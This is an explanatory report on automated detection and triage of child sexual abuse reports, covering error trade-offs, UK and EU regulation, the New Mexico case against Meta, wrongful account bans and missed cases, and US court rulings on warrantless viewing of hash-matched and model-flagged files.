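A model probably could not reach a trustworthy 99% from one conversation. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, a legal commentary on British proposals for automated detection, argues that such tools always lack context, and that for many offences information from outside the platform can make the difference between guilt and innocence.

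British rules already separate some of these decisions. *Online Safety* (2026), a November statement from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, recommends that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified CSAM. A separate measure recommends banning users who generate, share or upload child sexual exploitation and abuse content. Both measures still have to go through Parliament. *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice for user-to-user services* makes a similar distinction for hash matches. A provider with enough assurance in its technology may take the matched content down. Otherwise, it should treat the match as a reason for suspicion and review the content.

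### Whether such harms can have a price

Many people will find the ratio of 200 offensive because they see a child's abuse and five minutes of a moderator's time as different kinds of thing, and think no number of saved minutes could justify leaving a child with an abuser. No one has measured the ratio, either. A company that chooses it has a reason to choose a low one, because that saves the company money while children suffer the harm from missed cases.

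The usual reply is that every threshold implies a ratio between missed cases and false alarms. A provider that chooses the middle setting over the loose one misses 100 more urgent reports to avoid reviewing 79,800 more false alarms. It acts as though missing one urgent report is less bad than reviewing 798 false alarms. Leaving that ratio undocumented only makes it harder for victims and regulators to challenge.

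Having too few reviewers is a defence only if the provider cannot hire more, and a large company can. A provider without that option may simply be doing its best, just as a hospital that cannot treat everyone has not decided how much its patients' lives are worth.

The objection is stronger against using the numbers to decide how many reviewers to hire than against using them to order reports. Ordering the four reports in the small queue required comparing harms to different children, but not weighing those harms against money. Reviewers make such comparisons every day, and the alternative, reading reports in order of arrival, did nearly twice as much harm. Hiring decisions do weigh harm to children against money, and they are the ones a company should least be able to settle with a private formula.

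People can sometimes agree on a threshold without agreeing on a ratio. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (2026), a study of donated kidney allocation, reports its results for seven cost ratios fixed in advance, from 0.1 to 9. If we compare the three settings for the million reports in the same way, the middle one is best at every ratio from about 40 to about 800. A child-protection charity that favours 700 and a finance director who favours 50 would choose the same setting, if false alarms took up only review time and did no other harm.

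### A fixed minimum recall

A regulator could avoid the ratio by requiring a minimum recall, such as 95%, and letting the provider reduce false alarms as far as it can within that limit. The rule is easy to state, and the provider can't weaken it by claiming that its reviewers' time is unusually expensive.

However, a provider could meet a 95% minimum recall by escalating 950,000 of the million reports at random and leaving them in a queue for months, so the rule would also need a limit on waiting times. Recall could average 95% but be only 60% in one language. And a 95% minimum accepts 125 missed cases, so choosing it over 99% trades missed cases against false alarms just as a cost ratio does, but without showing the calculation. A minimum recall combined with a maximum wait still seems a better public rule than a cost ratio, because outsiders can check whether a provider has met it.

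*Minimum Standards of Accuracy in the Detection of Terrorism and CSEA Content* (2026), a May draft from the British regulator Ofcom, covers technology that Ofcom could require a service to use. The draft requires developers to report the false positive rate but sets no minimum recall. Assessors grade the developer's evidence, and the technology needs at least 80 points out of 100 for performance metrics and 60 overall. The points reflect the quality of the evidence, so a score of 80 doesn't mean the tool finds 80% of abuse material. The government published the final standards in September 2026. *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* is similarly open-ended, calling for "an appropriate balance between precision and recall" in perceptual hash matching.

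Ofcom had considered a stricter system, in which an independent tester would compare tools against benchmarks for measures such as accuracy and F1, but decided not to recommend it. Ofcom's *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026) reports that the National Crime Agency wanted test data with explicit ratios of illegal to harmless content. Ofcom did not necessarily agree that the ratio should be fixed, although it accepted that these tools work mostly on harmless material.

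The agency had a good point. The model with 95% recall and 98% specificity has an F1 of 0.96 on a test set where half the items are urgent, but 0.19 on the million reports. A pass mark for F1 would mean very little unless the regulator also specified what share of the test items should be urgent.

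## The record of errors: unusable reports, wrongful accusations and missed children

Police officers notice unusable reports because they have to close them, and people who lose an account over a false accusation often complain, sometimes to journalists. When nobody reads a report about a child, the child usually doesn't know it existed. The public record therefore covers false alarms much more fully than missed cases, and it seldom identifies the software behind either.

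### "Junk" tips in New Mexico

The most detailed public dispute over unusable reports comes from New Mexico, whose attorney general sued Meta in December 2023 over dangers to children on its services. In February 2026, an agent who investigates internet crimes against children testified to the jury that many of Meta's tips were "junk" and inferred that AI had produced them.

Jonathan Talley, who commands the state's investigators of these crimes, said much the same in May, when a judge heard the second part of the case without a jury. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records his testimony that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". About 75% of Meta's reports for New Mexico required a warrant because nobody at the company had reviewed them, a higher share than for any other platform. The judge accepted this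 evidence, but it is the account of one officer, whose department brought the case. The judgment doesn't define "junk" or state how many reports the percentage is based on.

NCMEC's evidence is harder to dismiss as partisan, because Meta has long given NCMEC money and Meta's lawyers stressed the relationship in their opening arguments. *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) describes the testimony of Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's Exploited Children Division. In 2023, McNulty wrote to Meta that its reports lacked credibility with police. Meta kept reporting the same viral memes, and its reports on hacked accounts pointed only to the original owner. About two thirds of the regional task forces were declining Meta's tips at the time.

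McNulty also said the reports had improved over the past two years or so. But in May, an executive of a child protection organisation told the judge of "ongoing quality issues" (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta's Exploitation Reporting Needs Work, NM Judge Told*). The executive added that message encryption had made it harder to give police reports they could act on.

When task forces decline a company's tips because too many are false alarms, officers also stop seeing the few that concern a child in danger. A better model won't help those children until police start reading the company's tips again.

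### Meta's reply and the REPORT Act

Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, told the jury in March that federal law was to blame for the over-reporting, in response to state officials who had called many of the tips "trash" (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). His argument has some merit because the penalties encourage over-reporting. The REPORT Act's new duty to report grooming would also probably have brought police more vague reports about conversations even if Meta had not changed its software.

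The law only partly explains these failures. McNulty's letter predates the REPORT Act, and she testified that the problems with memes and file labels had already gone on for years. Federal law doesn't prevent a company from ticking the "potential meme" box.

NCMEC's coding error sent lower-priority conversations straight to the task forces, and Meta discovered it only weeks before the agent testified to the jury in February. Some of the tips that New Mexico's officers found useless may therefore have been ones that Meta had labelled correctly.

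No public evidence shows which system wrote the tips. According to the judgment, Meta sent reports without human review, but software can file a report after a hash match without using a language model. A badly worded tip could come from a fixed template, a classifier's label or a hurried moderator. Settling the question would require Meta's logs of what flagged each item and what drafted the text.

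### What the court ordered

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. On August 6, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram had created a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million. *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (New Mexico Department of Justice, 2026) describes this as the first time a social media company has been held accountable for products that endanger children.

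The jury's penalty concerned what Meta told young users about risk, and $420 million of the second payment is for mental health and related treatment, so neither sum is a fine for bad tips. But the judge also rejected Meta's argument that a shortage of police was an independent cause of the exploitation, and set rules that last five years, several of which directly affect first-line review.

| Rule for New Mexico | Error it could reduce | Gap |
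|---|---|---|
| A person reviews each CyberTip about new CSAM before it goes to NCMEC | Unusable reports | Leaves out chats and known images |
| A person reads user reports of child exploitation within 48 hours | Missed cases | Many blackmailers set shorter deadlines |
| Meta disables all accounts of an adult who exploits a child, after one strike | Repeat offending | The rule includes no appeal |
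| Meta raises its detection rate for new CSAM by at least 5% | Missed cases | Nobody knows how much it misses |

The first rule may help police less than it appears to. If most of the tips that needed a warrant were hash matches that nobody had opened, officers will still need warrants for them. The rule also doesn't cover most of the growth in reports from the REPORT Act, because grooming reports often contain no images.

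The detection target has a deeper problem because Meta can count only the abuse material it finds. *Meta's Child Sex Abuse Shield Is Top Tier, Safety Expert Says* (Salvatore, 2026) reports that a safety specialist whom Meta called as a witness praised the company's detection as best in class but conceded that nobody can know how much material it misses. Suppose users upload 10,000 new abuse images in one year and Meta finds 6,000. If they upload 12,000 the next year and Meta finds 6,300, the count rises by 5% while the share found drops from 60% to 52.5%.

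The judge refused the state's request for an independent monitor because the proposed standards were too vague, so Meta will report on its own compliance twice a year. He did require Meta to test that changes to its reporting system work as Meta and NCMEC intended, which might have caught the routing error sooner. Meta told ABC News that it would appeal (*Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026). If it posts a bond, the five-year period pauses during the appeal.

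### Eight reports in one morning

Sixty-six interviews by Stanford researchers help explain why officers cannot simply skip unusable reports. In *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah (2024) combine these accounts into one imagined morning, when a detective finds eight new CyberTips.

Two of a detective's three reports are nearly identical. Each is about someone posting a single decades-old image, and nothing in them shows which uploader, if either, is abusing a child. The third contains a horrific new video. After searching it for clues for 30 minutes, the detective notices that the username, bobthecat4, differs by one digit from the username in a report sent to a local police force weeks ago.

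The next three are copies of a familiar meme and take 15 minutes to close. The seventh contains a file that nobody at the provider has opened, so the detective gets a warrant and finds the same meme. The last is a chat in which someone is blackmailing a child in the detective's state. A few lines are enough to recognise the blackmail, and the child needs help quickly.

A language model could put the blackmail chat first among these reports, if the law allows it to read the chat. Ordinary software could link the two usernames and label the memes. For the first two reports, Grossman and colleagues suggest adding outside information, such as whether an uploader's IP address has been used to share CSAM on file-sharing networks.

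Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* gives several reasons why providers don't send better reports. Some executives won't assign engineers to the work, and experienced safety staff leave without writing down what they know. NCMEC could publish a guide to the most useful fields, but it hesitates to put best practice in writing. A federal appeals court has held that NCMEC is a government body or agent, so its instructions could undermine the voluntary status of companies' searches. New staff at small platforms have to learn from larger companies instead.

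The interviews are good evidence of how triage fails, but not of how often it fails. Grossman and colleagues call the share of reports that are memes "unknown but significant", and the detective's morning they describe is only an example.

### What police forces found in their referrals

European police figures come closer to a rate. In 2022 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, published figures for the referrals the Irish police received from NCMEC in 2020. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office publishes a similar count.

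| | Ireland, 2020 | Germany, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 4,192 | 205,728 |
| Confirmed as CSAM (Ireland) or criminally relevant (Germany) | 852 (20%) | 106,353 (52%) |
| Found not to be CSAM (Ireland) or not criminally relevant (Germany) | 471 (11%) | 99,375 (48%) |

The two countries counted different things, so the table doesn't show that reports to Germany were better. In Ireland, 68% of referrals fell into neither group, so it would be wrong to call four out of five referrals false alarms. Irish police considered 409 referrals, about 10%, actionable. In Germany, a report can fail the test because the conduct is not a crime under German law, even if the provider described it accurately and American law required the report.

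These figures also do not give the error rate of any model, because they combine hash matches, classifier flags and user complaints, and cover only what companies chose to send. If German police spent ten minutes on each report that proved not to be criminal, they would spend about 16,600 hours in total, or roughly a year of full-time work for ten officers.

A person named in a mistaken referral may have no way to appeal, because police who never contact them have no reason to tell them about it. The Irish group argued that the police were unlawfully keeping data on people they had already cleared.

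### A father's photographs for a doctor

In August 2022, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on a San Francisco father she called Mark. In February 2021, his young son had painful genital swelling, and a nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation. The doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had copied the photographs to his Google account, where software flagged one of them. Two days after he took the photographs, Google disabled the account, and he lost his e-mail, his contacts, years of family photographs and his phone number.

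Mark appealed through Google's form and explained the infection. Google refused within days and gave no further reason. Google's report had also led the San Francisco police to open an investigation and obtain warrants for his searches, messages, location history and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark sent Google the police report, but Google did not restore the account.

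Human reviewers shared in this error. Google told Hill that its staff had reviewed the images and had not seen a rash or redness. They also found an older video in the account that they considered a problem, showing a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. The classifier was arguably right that the photograph showed a child's genitals, but it and the reviewers lacked Mark's reason for taking it, which he had already given in his appeal.

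Hill found a second father, in Texas, with almost the same story. Her evidence is strong because she drew on police records and Google's answers. But two cases can't show how common the mistake is among the more than 600,000 reports Google made in 2021, or the more than 270,000 accounts it disabled that year.

### Mistaken bans on Meta's services

Complaints about false accusations became much more common in 2025. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, published that August, reports that tens of thousands of people had complained for months about mistaken bans from Instagram and Facebook. More than 500 contacted the BBC. Many said Meta had accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, though others had lost accounts over cybersecurity or "account integrity". Meta acknowledged wrongly banning some Facebook groups but denied any wider problem.

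A former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May over alleged child sexual exploitation and spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the ban. Meta restored the account at the end of July and apologised, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about him, this time from Facebook as well. He got his Facebook account back two days later, but not his Instagram account, and was afraid the police would come to his door.

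Meta locked a 21-year-old in Texas out of her account for just over two weeks and never told her which post was the cause. She wondered whether it was a picture of herself and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops. That would fit the weakness of age estimation for young women, but it is only her guess. She got the account back about seven hours after the BBC raised her case with Meta's press office.

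People without a journalist's help had fewer options. Meta lets users appeal, and a failed appeal makes the ban permanent. Users told the BBC that the only way to reach a person was to pay for Meta's verified subscription, and that even this often didn't work. Similar complaints continued into 2026. One woman told WMAR, a Baltimore television station, that Meta had wrongly accused her. She also works occasionally at a preschool and could lose that job over such an accusation. In response to these cases, Meta has repeated that people can appeal if they think it has made a mistake. It has also opened an account support hub, according to WRTV's *Indy restaurant owner says Meta wrongfully accused her of child exploitation*.

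The number of mistaken bans is unknown. A petition against wrongful bans had more than 36,000 signatures when the BBC wrote about it and reportedly had more than 55,000 by the time of ABC7 Chicago's *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'*, but people who were never banned can also sign. Even a small error rate could affect many people. Meta announced in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery involving children, and a 1% error rate would mean 6,350 wrongful removals.

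WRTV reports that Meta acted on 9.9 million items for child sexual exploitation in the last quarter of 2025, up from 4.6 million in the first. The rise could reflect more abuse, better detection, stricter rules or more mistakes, and Meta's published counts don't separate these causes. Meta changed its policy on child exploitation three times in the summer of 2025.

Users quoted in Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’* blame a flaw in Meta's AI. They may be right that software made the decisions, but they can't see which software, and the BBC found no evidence of which it was either. It is also unclear how often Meta reported banned users to NCMEC. The law required a report if Meta believed an account had shared CSAM, so some of these users may be awaiting police review without knowing it.

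In June 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, issued its first ruling on a permanent ban. It upheld the ban of an account that had threatened a journalist. But the Oversight Board (2026) also called for published figures on disabled accounts and for fair appeals that let users give written reasons and that prioritize human review in edge cases.

Meta's Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. Many commenters said they couldn't appeal or had never received an explanation, and some believed that no person had reviewed their case, even on appeal. Comments like these come from people with a grievance, so they show how appeals go wrong but not how often.

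### Children whose reports waited

The best-documented missed cases come from official inquiries and prosecutions, and people were the first readers in both of the following examples.

In July 2012, police in Toronto sent Britain's national child-protection unit, CEOP, the names of more than 2,000 people in Britain who had bought films from a Canadian company that sold footage of naked boys. CEOP didn't pass the names to local forces until November 2013. One of the buyers, Myles Bradbury, was a doctor who treated children with cancer at a Cambridge hospital, and he went on abusing patients while CEOP held the list. The hospital suspended him only after a patient's family complained. He later admitted offences against 18 boys and was jailed in 2014.

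The purchase record was much like the two matching reports on the imagined detective's desk. It showed that Bradbury had bought films, but not that he was abusing anyone. A model that read only the list would have had no reason to put him first. Checking the names against the medical register might have provided one.

In August 2024, the US Justice Department's inspector general published an audit of the FBI's handling of tips about sexual offences against children. The auditors examined more than 300 cases and asked the FBI to look again at 42 of them. In one, a registered sex offender continued abusing a child for about 15 months after the FBI first received a tip about him. A fixed rule that sent every tip about a registered offender to a person the same day would have been enough to bring this one to someone's attention, but that person would still have had to act on it.

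### Why missed cases surface late

People outside the review queue brought both failures to light. In Britain, a family complained about the doctor, and in the United States, auditors opened old files. When a provider wrongly closes a report, neither safeguard exists. The police receive nothing, and the child may never learn that anyone flagged the conversation. The mistake usually emerges only if police catch the offender some other way and then ask the provider for its old records.

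By then, the records of an item that the provider decided not to report may be gone, because the one-year retention rule covers only reported material.

Companies also have little incentive to publish a missed case, because doing so could bring lawsuits and bad publicity. Criminal trials reveal some of these cases, but only when police have identified an offender, so cases with an unidentified offender are the most likely to stay hidden.

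Surveys show that many more children are abused than appear in reports, but they don't distinguish children whose reports were closed from children whose abuse was never reported. An expert witness in New Mexico estimated that 70,784 children in the state experienced sexual abuse involving technology in 2023. The state's investigators receive dozens of CyberTips a month about sextortion on Instagram. Most of that gap is probably children who told no one, and a better first-line reviewer would not help them.

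### How often human reviewers are wrong

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that the company's reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case out of ten. That figure is old and covers every kind of content, from nudity to hate speech, and child exploitation may be easier or harder to judge.

In Meta's more recent internal tests, language models made 13% fewer errors than people, but the reported results don't include either error rate. If people still made the wrong call 10% of the time, the models would be wrong 8.7% of the time, or 87,000 times in a million decisions. The 13% figure also doesn't show how many of the errors were missed cases.

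Human reviewers can catch many bad reports. Amazon's reviewers, for example, rejected more than a million of the company's own. Human review works less well when the deciding fact is outside the image. Google's reviewers looked at Mark's photograph and made the same mistake as the classifier. A second reviewer with the same material would probably have agreed, because the nurse's request was not in the picture. Meta's moderator also confirmed Ryan's ban before the company reversed it.

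## The law on machine scanning and on police use of its results

Google's reviewers misjudged Mark's photographs of his son, but it mattered legally that they had looked at them. In much of the United States, police may open a reported file without a warrant if someone at the provider has already viewed it, but not if only software has scanned it. European law regulates whether a provider may scan private messages in the first place, and also limits what the provider may leave to software.

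### Repeating a private search

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so it doesn't cover a search that a company makes for its own reasons. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court explained what police may do after such a search. FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder inside a tube and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agent took the bags out again without a warrant. The Court allowed this because it was virtually certain that the parcel held nothing else of significance, and that the agent would learn nothing more than FedEx had told him.

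The agent also tested some of the powder, which FedEx had not done. The Court allowed the test because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing cocaine.

*Walter v. United States* (1980) limits the rule. Boxes of pornographic films went to the wrong company, whose employees read the explicit labels and called the FBI. Agents then watched the films without a warrant. Five justices found a violation, though they disagreed about why. Two of them reasoned in the lead opinion that watching the films was a new search because the employees had only read the labels.

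A moderator who opens a file before reporting it is in the same position as the FedEx employees. A hash match is harder to classify, because nobody at the provider has opened this user's file, although someone once viewed a file with the same hash. Courts disagree about whether police who open the user's file are repeating an earlier search or conducting a new one.

### The split over hash matches

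Six federal appeals courts have ruled on whether police need a warrant to open files that software has flagged as exact matches. In the most recent case, Google had found four illegal files in Richard Brillhart's accounts. Its staff had viewed three, and its software had matched the fourth. A police officer in Florida opened all four without a warrant. Newsom (2026), in *United States v. Brillhart*, wrote for the Eleventh Circuit that the officer didn't need one.

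The Second Circuit had reached the opposite result on similar facts. Ryan Maher e-mailed a file to himself and Google's software matched it. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened it, but a New York State Police investigator did. In *United States v. Maher*, Raggi (2024) wrote that the investigator should have gotten a warrant first.

| Court | Case | States include | Warrant needed to open an exact match? |
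|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick* (2018) | Texas, Louisiana | No |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller* (2020) | Ohio, Michigan | No |
| Eleventh Circuit | *Brillhart* (July 2026) | Florida, Georgia | No |
| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson* (2021) | California, Washington | Yes |
| Second Circuit | *Maher* (October 2024) | New York, Connecticut | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers* (March 2026) | Virginia, Maryland | Yes |

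The courts that require no warrant rely on the accuracy of hash matching. Newsom cites an estimate that the chance of two different files sharing a hash is about one in nine quintillion, and argues that a computer comparing hashes is less likely to mix up two pictures than a person comparing them by eye. The other courts don't really dispute this, though Raggi notes that the government offered no evidence about Google's own technology.

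Raggi and Newsom disagree mainly about what police learn when they open the file. In Raggi's view, Google learned from the match only that two numbers were the same, while the investigator learned what the picture showed. Google apparently doesn't keep the original pictures, so it couldn't have described this one. Newsom replies that a private search doesn't have to be as thorough as the police search that follows, as long as both cover the same file. He also rejects the comparison with the film labels in *Walter*, because software computes a hash from the whole file. Google's report includes a standard code for what the earlier reviewer saw, such as an adolescent in a sexual act.

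Both judges have a point, because a hash identifies a picture almost perfectly without showing it. The investigator in Maher's case described the image in her application to search his e-mail accounts, which suggests that seeing it gave her information the match had not. Newsom would answer that the investigator learned nothing material, because she already knew the file was child sexual abuse material.

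The courts also disagree about whose privacy the provider's employee invaded. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so Maher could not have objected if police had searched the other user's file. Raggi concludes that Google's viewing of that file could not end Maher's rights in his own copy. Newsom thinks the earlier viewing weakens the suspect's privacy claim, because the match shows that the same file is now in his account.

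Defendants who win this argument often stay convicted. Maher's conviction stood because the police had believed in good faith that they needed no warrant, but the Ninth Circuit vacated Wilson's. The good-faith argument gets weaker once a court has ruled that police need a warrant, so an officer in New York who opened an unviewed match today would find it hard to make.

### Wisconsin and the petition to the Supreme Court

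State courts can reach their own conclusions. In January 2023, Snapchat's software flagged a 16-second video in Michael Gasper's account. Nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC watched it. According to the State Bar of Wisconsin, the first person to watch it was an employee of Wisconsin's justice department, who had no warrant. A detective then watched it and used what he saw to get a warrant for Gasper's home and devices. Investigators found ten illegal files on his phone.

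The trial judge excluded all of this evidence. In January 2026, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed it back in, reasoning that Snapchat's scan had made it virtually certain what the video showed. Two justices rejected that reasoning but would still have let prosecutors use the files from the phone. One of them, Justice Crawford, thought the CyberTip would have given police enough for a search warrant even if they had never watched the video.

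A month later, the same court decided a case in which a Google employee had viewed the defendant's files before Google reported them. Police again opened the files without a warrant, but this time the court unanimously upheld the conviction, Courthouse News reported. The two cases show that prosecution is much simpler when someone at the provider has already viewed the files.

Gasper asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take his case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyers, Riedel and Owens (2026), argue that the police expanded a search that only a computer had made. Wisconsin at first declined to respond, but the Court asked it for a reply in May and scheduled the petition for the justices' conference on September 28, according to the docket for *Michael Joseph Gasper, Petitioner v. Wisconsin* (2026).

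The case was a poor one for settling the disagreement. In *Brief in Opposition*, Wisconsin's lawyers (Kaul, Conway and Blimling, 2026) accept that courts are divided but point out that Gasper has not been convicted and can still make other arguments in the trial court. They add that the files on his phone would stay in evidence even if he won on this point. If the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, it would not be endorsing Wisconsin's ruling, because it turns down most petitions for reasons unrelated to their merits.

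### Matches that are not exact

The courts in the table treated the matches before them as exact, but Google's video tool flags a video if any part of it matches known material, even if the user has slightly altered the video or mixed in innocent footage. In 2020, the tool flagged about 220 files in Stephen Johnson's account, and Google sent 19 CyberTips without anyone viewing the files.

Pan (2026), in *United States v. Johnson*, wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the court knew of no ruling that had applied the private-search rule to an inexact match, and the court declined to be the first to do so. It still upheld Johnson's conviction. The detective had opened three or four of the files, but on a prosecutor's advice he then applied for a warrant without mentioning what he had seen. The magistrate judge told him he didn't need one. The court assumed that the first viewing was unlawful and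 held that the detective could rely on the judge's advice.

In Gasper's case, Wisconsin may already have gone further than the D.C. Circuit was willing to go. Snapchat used PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash, and NCMEC confirmed the match by comparing Gasper's video with "visually similar files". The detective testified that he had never received a PhotoDNA match without abuse material attached. This is reassuring, but it is one officer's experience rather than a measured error rate.

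### What changes when a language model reads the file

Newsom emphasises that a person had already judged the picture that Google's software matched, and in a footnote he leaves open whether a private search needs any human involvement at all. When a model flags a new photograph or a grooming chat, no person has judged that material, so his reasoning doesn't cover it, even in the states where police may open an exact match.

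Some objections to hash matching would be weaker against a language model. The model reads the suspect's own messages, so nobody has to rely on a review of someone else's file. It can also describe what it found in as much detail as a moderator would.

Accuracy is the main obstacle. Because grooming is rare, even a detector that does very well in tests can be wrong about most of the chats it flags. An officer who opened the flagged chats would then mostly be reading innocent people's private conversations, which the warrant requirement exists to prevent. Even if 99% of flags were correct, ten of every thousand flagged chats would still be innocent.

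A model's summary also resembles the film labels in *Walter* more than a hash does, because it describes the contents in words and leaves out much that police would learn by reading the whole conversation. A prosecutor could answer that nobody had examined the films in *Walter*, whereas the model has processed every message. No appellate ruling appears to have settled this, so an officer who relied on a model's flag would have little basis for claiming good faith.

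In a separate opinion in Johnson's case, Judge Randolph compares Google's software to a trained dog that sniffs out drugs in a closed container, and finds it of no constitutional importance that no person viewed the files. The comparison fits a language model less well than a program that only labels files as abuse material or not, because the model may also report names, ages, health problems and plans to meet. The same difference matters if police run their own model on an attachment they haven't opened. An accurate yes-or-no classifier resembles the cocaine test in *Jacobsen*, but a model that summarises the conversation reveals much more than whether there is a crime.

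### Whether terms of service settle the question

Randolph's main argument is that Johnson had no reasonable expectation of privacy, because Google had told him that it might check his files and would report illegal ones. If courts generally accepted this, police could open anything a provider sent them without a warrant, whether a person or a machine had flagged it.

Raggi rejects the argument as applied to Google's terms, in which Google told users that it "may" review content but also "please don't assume that we do". She leaves open whether firmer terms could change the result. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled in May 2026 that a user named Adam Blocker had given up his Fourth Amendment rights in his files by accepting a provider's terms.

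In June, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police search a person when they make a technology company hand over location data (Law360, *Justices Clarify Geofence Warrant Standards*). *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues, 2026), filed for Blocker in October, asks the Court to apply the same reasoning to terms of service. It quotes the majority's view that people don't share private information with the government just by using a phone in ordinary ways. Randolph thinks *Chatrie* is different, because a phone produces location data automatically while a user chooses to upload abuse material. His distinction is less persuasive when a model wrongly flags a user who has uploaded nothing illegal.

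### The cost of a warrant and the value of a first look

Police can usually still see the file when a warrant is required. Raggi accepts that a hash match may well give them probable cause, which is a much lower standard than virtual certainty. A model's flag might be enough too, especially if the CyberTip explains what the model found and how often its flags are correct, because a bare statement that "AI detected grooming" gives a judge little evidence to assess.

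The burden of getting warrants is mostly officers' time. Suppose a detective receives 2,000 reports a year and three quarters need a warrant, the share that New Mexico's investigators gave for Meta's reports. At an hour each, the applications would take 1,500 hours, most of a working year. A moderator who spent five minutes on each of those 1,500 reports would need 125 hours. The real gap is probably smaller because one application can cover many files, as it did in Johnson's case.

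Warrants also account for only part of the delay. Google reported Maher's file in January 2020, and NCMEC sent it to the police seven weeks later. Police viewed Gasper's video seven weeks after he uploaded it, without first seeking a warrant, and his lawyers challenge that viewing. Police may search without a warrant if they reasonably believe that someone is in immediate danger. This could cover a boy whose blackmailer has set a nine o'clock deadline, but only if the deadline is obvious from the report before anyone opens the attachment.

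Police in every state have a much stronger legal case for viewing material without a warrant if a person at the provider has looked at it first, even in the circuits that require a warrant for a hash match. This applies only to what that person opened. In an earlier case, the Eleventh Circuit allowed a federal agent to view a video that a private person had already watched, but not a second video that the person hadn't. In the invented sextortion report, the reviewer read four of the 34 messages, so a defence lawyer could argue that police needed a warrant for the other 30. A review console should therefore log which messages and files a person opened, and the reviewer should read the whole chat when it is short.

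That argument would probably fail in the boy's case, because he was part of the conversation and chose to report it. Police could also ask him for his copy. The warrant problem is much more serious for private files and chats that a provider's software flags when nobody has complained.

Government orders to scan create a different risk, because a search the government compels is no longer private. A defendant in New Mexico could argue that the court's detection target has made Meta's scanning compulsory, although Meta could reply that it scanned for its own reasons long before the order. Ordering a provider to review the reports it already receives is less risky, because the provider doesn't have to search anyone's account.

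### Scanning private messages in the European Union

In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. From December 2020 it applied to messaging apps and web-based e-mail as well as telephone companies, which left providers without a clear legal basis for scanning private messages. Facebook stopped scanning them in Europe for several months.

Regulation 2021/1232 created a temporary exemption that lets providers voluntarily scan private messages, but not audio calls, for known and new CSAM and for grooming. The European Parliament and the Council extended it once, to April 3, 2026, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it by another two years. A provider that scans after April 3, 2026 needs a further extension or a different legal basis, and should check which one it has before switching on a grooming detector.

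The exemption's conditions did not suit language models well in any case. Software that scans text is allowed to detect patterns that point to abuse, but it must not be able to work out the substance of the conversation. A classifier that produces only a score could arguably meet this condition, but a model that lists the child's age, the threat and the deadline clearly does not. For grooming, the software must also rely on objective risk factors, such as the age difference between the two people.

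For Europe, the exemption also answers the question that Newsom left open. A provider may report a hash match to police or a clearinghouse automatically, but a person has to confirm new material or suspected grooming first. A language model could therefore decide which such cases a moderator reads next, but it could not report them without a person's confirmation.

### The negotiations on a permanent law

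The European Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022. It would let authorities order a provider to search for known material, new material and grooming, including in private messages. Opponents call this "chat control". Supporters say voluntary scanning leaves children's protection up to each company, which can stop at any time.

The EU's data protection authorities advised removing grooming from the proposal in 2022 because they considered scanning everyone's conversations for it disproportionate. In November 2023, the Parliament took the position that courts should issue scanning orders only for people or groups under reasonable suspicion, and that the orders should not cover end-to-end encrypted messages. The Council did not agree its position until November 2025, allowing negotiations with the Parliament to begin. It dropped compulsory scanning and proposed making permanent the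 exemption that allows voluntary scanning.

The Council and the Parliament disagree mainly about whether a provider may scan the messages of people nobody suspects. The Council's version would let providers choose to do this. Under the Parliament's approach, a model could read a suspect's messages after a court order but could not search a whole service for grooming, which would make it much less useful for finding offenders nobody has reported.

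### Limits on purely automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits what a provider may do with a model's answer. Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person must be able to involve a human and contest the outcome.

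Reporting someone to the police as a suspected child abuser would almost certainly count as a significant effect, and permanently closing an account that holds years of e-mail probably would too, but changing a report's place in a queue probably would not. Closing a child's report unread is the hardest case to classify. It could severely affect the child, but the law's usual examples are people refused a loan or a job, and it is unclear whether the article covers a decision to do nothing.

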